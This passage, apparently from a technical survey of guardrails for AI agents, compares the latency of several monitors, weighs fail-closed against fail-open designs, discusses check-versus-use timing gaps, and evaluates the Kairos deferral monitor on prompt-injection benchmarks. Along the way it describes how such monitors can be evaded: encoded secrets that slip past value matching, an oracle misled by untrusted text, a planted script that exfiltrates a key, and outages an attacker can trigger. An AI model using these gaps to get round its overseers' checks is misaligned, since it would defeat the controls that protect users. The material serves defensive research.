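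The rules reduced the number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9 per person, but the total time people spent was not reliably lower once Yan counted the time spent writing the rules. The rules also blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the unwanted behaviour than individual approval did, and 14.5 points less than the model's review. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133 when asked. The three designs differed in several ways, so the study can't isolate the effect of writing rules, but it does show that people may separate policy from individual decisions and still make most of those decisions one at a time.

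### How long a check takes

The machine time a guardrail adds depends mainly on whether it calls a language model. *AgentWall* (2026) describes a rule engine for agents on a user's own computer. *Parallax* (2026) and *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describe systems that run checks that need less computation before calling a model. The table compares their figures with those for ActPlane, which enforces rules in the kernel, and Kairos, which enforces them at the boundary of a virtual machine.

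| System | Added time | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| AgentWall | 0.2 ms on average | Rule evaluation only, on a handful of test requests |
| Parallax, rules | Under 1 ms (median) | Matching an action against patterns |
| Parallax, guard model | 2.1 s (median) | A call to Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Agent-Sentry, model for every action | 2.4 s per task | Two calls to a model |
| Agent-Sentry, model for doubtful actions | 0.07 s per task on average | Rules, plus a model for 3.1% of decisions |
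| ActPlane | 1.9% on recorded agent work, 6.5% when compiling the Linux kernel | 32 active rules, none of which blocked anything |
| Kairos | 1.9 ms per file operation, 1.15 ms per web request | Passing through the monitor, without any call to a model |

These systems ran on different hardware and did different work, so only large differences in their results mean much. An isolated enforcer adds little delay to an agent that already waits seconds for each reply from its own model. A separate judge can add a second or two to every action it reviews. Agent-Sentry's average delay is low because few actions reach the judge, but those that do wait about 1.2 seconds.

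AgentWall's figure doesn't include gathering evidence. In the hotel email example, comparing 0.83 with 0.7 takes almost no time, but the rule can't run until the detector has read the message. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) reports these times separately. Fetching the policy took at most 0.3 ms, and simple checks such as a search for personal data took 0.03 to 0.4 ms. Checks by a language model took 150 to 500 ms, so a fixed rule that depends on a model's findings is about as slow as the model.

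Laboratory figures can also be too low. *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) measured 5 to 7 microseconds for a check on outgoing data and 39 to 56 microseconds for writing the audit record in a test version that kept everything in memory. In the real product, which wrote the record to a database, the medians were 3.68 and 6.34 milliseconds, at least a hundred times as long but still hardly noticeable to a user.

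*SARC* (2026) concludes that a check should take no longer than the tool call it governs, and that designers should turn any judgement in ordinary language into a rule or a small classifier beforehand. This is sensible for a lookup that runs thousands of times an hour, but less convincing for a payment or an email to a stranger, where a two-second delay is worthwhile if the judge detects a problem that nobody wrote a rule for.

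### When a part fails to answer

Separate parts have to communicate, and any of them may be slow or unavailable while an action waits for a decision. The travel agency has to decide whether its guardrail should fail closed or fail open when that happens.

| Failure | If the guardrail fails closed | If it fails open |
|---|---|---|
| The detector times out on the hotel email | The email waits, and the employee may have to confirm the booking by phone | The passport number goes out unchecked |
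| The decision service is unreachable | Every tool call stops, including harmless ones | Every tool call runs unchecked |
| The log can't accept a record | A permitted email waits | The email goes out, and no auditor can replay the decision |

Suppose the detector is down while the assistant writes 200 emails to unapproved addresses, and 1% of such emails contain personal data, as before. If the guardrail fails closed, it holds up 198 permitted emails to stop two violations. If it fails open, the two violations go out. An agency might accept that for restaurant bookings, but probably not for passport numbers. The estimate of two holds only if the failure is unrelated to what the emails contain. If an outsider can cause the failure, failing open lets that person choose when emails go out unchecked.

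The agency can use different settings for different cases. Its rule permits any email to an approved recipient whatever the score, so those emails can still go out while the detector is down. When the decision service is unreachable, the enforcement point could apply a local copy of the policy, as long as the copy has an expiry date.

A person can also take over. Yan built a proxy that asks the user when no rule applies, when the call to its classifier fails, or when the classifier reports low confidence. This works for an occasional failure, but during a long outage the agency's staff would receive all 200 emails for review and would probably approve most of them without reading them. Claude Code instead asks the user to take over after the judge has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. If no user is present, it stops.

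The time limit itself decides how often these cases arise. Parallax's guard model took longer than 3.4 seconds in 5% of checks and longer than 4.8 seconds in 1%. If a task needs 20 such checks and their delays are independent, a limit of 3.4 seconds would cause at least one failure in

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

of tasks. With a limit of 4.8 seconds, the figure is 18%. A guardrail that fails closed can therefore interrupt a lot of work even though each check is reliable.

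The system can safely retry a check, but not always an action. If the assistant loses its connection just after handing over the hotel email, it can't determine whether the email was sent, and retrying may send it twice. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) avoids this by making each approval valid for one attempt. The system marks the approval as used just before the action starts, and it stays used even if the system then crashes. This prevents a second copy, but the hotel may not get the email at all until somebody approves it again.

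### When something changes after the check

Evidence such as the agency's copied list of hotels can go out of date between a check and the action, and so can an approval. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) looked for it in 66 AgentDojo tasks and judged that 56 had a step that relied on an earlier reading still being true.

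Lilienthal and Hong tried three remedies with GPT-4o as the agent. Rewriting the user's request to discourage vulnerable plans reduced their number only from 55 to 53. An automatic detector that used only the tools' descriptions found 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's own solutions and 14% in the agent's plans. Joining two tools into one operation cut the average gap between them from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. Together, the three remedies reduced the share of runs with a vulnerability from 12% to 8%. A shorter gap makes a change during it less likely, but if one occurs, the action still goes ahead.

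The problem also occurs outside benchmarks. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites later work that found the same gap in ten open-source browser agents, because a web page can change between the agent's plan and its click. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories, all since fixed, from three agent products. In five, an approval remained valid after the facts behind it had changed. In the other 12, the facts hadn't changed, but the approval had never covered the action that ran.

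Santos-Grueiro proposes checking again as the action takes effect, in the same indivisible operation. The service that makes the change, such as the one that records a payment, must find a complete and current justification for that exact change.

Checking each condition separately isn't enough. Suppose an employee approves a payment for version 7 of a booking. The booking changes to version 8, a manager approves the payment for that version, and then the manager withdraws. A program that looks for a live approval finds the employee's, and one that looks for an approval of the current version finds the manager's. Both conditions seem to hold, yet no live approval covers version 8. The service should accept the payment only if

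∃ *J* such that *J* meets every condition

where *J* is a single justification. The faulty program tests only that, for every condition, some *J* meets it.

This final check added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to a process that took about 50 milliseconds. It can also abort legitimate work when the service that issues approvals is down. But a late refusal doesn't always waste the agent's work. In one test, agents fixed a bug and tried to publish the code to the live system after their permission to do so had been withdrawn without notice. An ordinary service accepted all 12 unauthorised changes, and the protected one accepted none. In 11 of the 12 protected cases, the agent then published to a test system for which it had separate permission. The instructions had named this alternative, so agents may recover less often when their instructions don't include one.

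### Kairos and the cost of deciding early

Repeating a check at the last moment helps when the facts have changed. In other cases, the first check comes too early for anyone to know whether the action is part of an attack. The planted commit script that Kairos stopped looked like ordinary setup when the agent installed it. A monitor that must allow or deny the action at that point will either let some attacks through or block a lot of normal work.

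Kairos adds a third answer, "defer". It holds the new script in a copy of the files that only the agent uses, and the agent keeps working. When the script later tries to send out the key, Kairos refuses the request, and a judge called the oracle then discards the script on this evidence. The oracle can be a language model, a person or another policy engine.

The policy comes first. Kairos refuses any action that an explicit rule forbids. It releases an action if the values that steer it, such as the recipient or the command, come from trusted sources and the destination may receive the data. Everything else goes to the oracle, which can never overturn a refusal. To decide whether a value *x* is trusted, Kairos compares it with the set *T* of values that have arrived from trusted sources:

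*x* is trusted if norm(*x*) = norm(*t*) for some *t* in *T*

where "norm" ignores spaces and capital letters. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to write to a new hotel, and the address comes from the hotel's website. The address isn't in *T*, so Kairos defers the email. It gives the assistant a stand-in confirmation and lets it continue. Before the email goes out, the oracle receives the employee's request, the source of the address and a record of what the assistant has done since.

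How long Kairos can wait depends on the action. It can hold changes to files, as Tether does, and it can hold a request that returns only a confirmation. It can't hold a request for information, because the agent needs the real reply, so the oracle has to decide before the request is sent. The same should apply to booking a room, since the assistant needs to know whether the hotel has one. But the prototype chooses what to hold by the type of web request, so it would probably hold the booking and return a stand-in answer. It also keeps only one group of held actions open at a time, so a second doubtful action can force an early decision on the first. Kairos doesn't hold the agent's written reply to the user.

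*Kairos* guarantees that nothing leaves without release, assuming that the agent has no unmonitored route out, the company that runs its model isn't helping the attacker, and the host and monitor work correctly. Releasing the right actions also depends on the agent not deliberately disguising the values it passes on, since an encoded secret would no longer match the original. The oracle reads untrusted text, which may mislead it into releasing something harmful.

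In the main experiment, GPT-4.1 was both the agent and the oracle on AgentDojo. A strict version of Kairos refused everything that the full version would have deferred. Another test used AgentDyn, with GPT-4o as the agent.

| Benchmark | Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| | Strict Kairos | About the same as Kairos | 42.7% | 34.7% |
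| | Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |
| AgentDyn | None | 37.8% | 53.3% | 55.5% |
| | Kairos | 1.7% | 51.7% | 37.1% |

On AgentDojo, the fixed policy provided the protection, and deferring to the oracle doubled the number of ordinary tasks completed. In the harmless runs, the policy allowed 83% of actions without consulting the oracle, which wrongly refused only one of the rest. If a person were the oracle, they would be asked to approve the remaining 17%, although Kairos would group related requests.

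The strict version removes both the waiting and the oracle, so the comparison doesn't show how much the waiting contributed. A model that judged each doubtful action immediately might also have recovered much of the lost work. The benchmarks aren't well suited to settling this, because none of their attacks consists of several steps that each look legitimate, as the planted script does. They also simulate their tools, so Kairos ran through an adapter instead of at a real system boundary. Each configuration ran only once.

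Deferral also uses more tokens and can reduce task success. The oracle increased token use by 17.7% in harmless runs and 33.6% under attack. On AgentDyn, tasks in which the agent continued past one held action kept 90% of their success rate, but those with two or more kept only 62%. Later steps may depend on an action that never happens, and Kairos can undo the agent's changes to files but not its memory of them. When an attacker rewrote the planted text over six rounds, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4% without a defence. The attacks that succeeded despite the defence exploited tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document.

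### "No free lunch"

Kairos appears to contradict an earlier claim by Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025). In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, they proposed that no guardrail can minimise missed harm, keep a model's answers useful, and avoid needless blocks and delays all at once. They argued that making a guardrail stricter must make it worse in some other way.

They tested ten dedicated guardrails and four general language models. Each general model judged text with a simple prompt, a detailed prompt, and a prompt that asked for written reasoning. Five collections of test prompts contained attacks and five were harmless. Two of the harmless collections consisted of prompts that only looked harmful, such as questions about medicine or law. The table gives F1 scores for one collection of each kind and the average delay on the attacks.

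| Guardrail | Harmless prompts that look harmful | Attacks | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Content Safety | 1.000 | 0.162 | 0.07 s |
| Enkrypt AI's API | 0.920 | 0.843 | 0.05 s |
| GPT-4o, simple prompt | 0.975 | 0.819 | 1.0 s |
| GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 0.962 | 0.909 | 1.5 s |
| GPT-4o, with reasoning | 0.956 | 0.897 | 4.8 s |

Azure's service had a perfect score on the harmless prompts but missed most of the attacks. The trade-off was smaller for GPT-4o, which caught more attacks with the detailed prompt but raised a few more false alarms. Adding written reasoning made it slower and slightly worse on both collections.

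No guardrail was best at everything, but this doesn't prove that none could be. Kumar and colleagues compared finished products at fixed settings, and some of their results suggest that a guardrail can be improved with little loss elsewhere. A detailed prompt raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on all five collections of attacks, by 3 to 9 points, and lowered its score on the harmless collections by at most 0.6. Enkrypt AI's API beat the service from Guardrails AI on all ten collections and was faster, so a customer who switched would apparently lose nothing. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, so an independent test of that comparison would be useful.

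Later work supports a narrower claim. Under Ray's theorem, a rule that already makes the best use of its evidence can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other, but better evidence can reduce both. In Anthropic's figures for auto mode, where the evidence stayed the same, a quick first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of those that went beyond the user's request. Adding a second stage, which reasons about whatever the first one flags, reduced wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Kairos did better by sending doubtful cases to a judge with more information, but this used extra tokens and put some actions on hold.

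Wrongful blocks also affect agents differently from chatbots. Kumar and colleagues treated each blocked answer as lost, which is reasonable for a chatbot. When auto mode blocks a command, Claude Code gets the reason and usually finds another way, so according to Anthropic a false alarm typically leads to one retry. The travel agency would lose little if the assistant could leave out the passport number and send the rest of the email, but it would lose more if the hotel needed the number to confirm the room.
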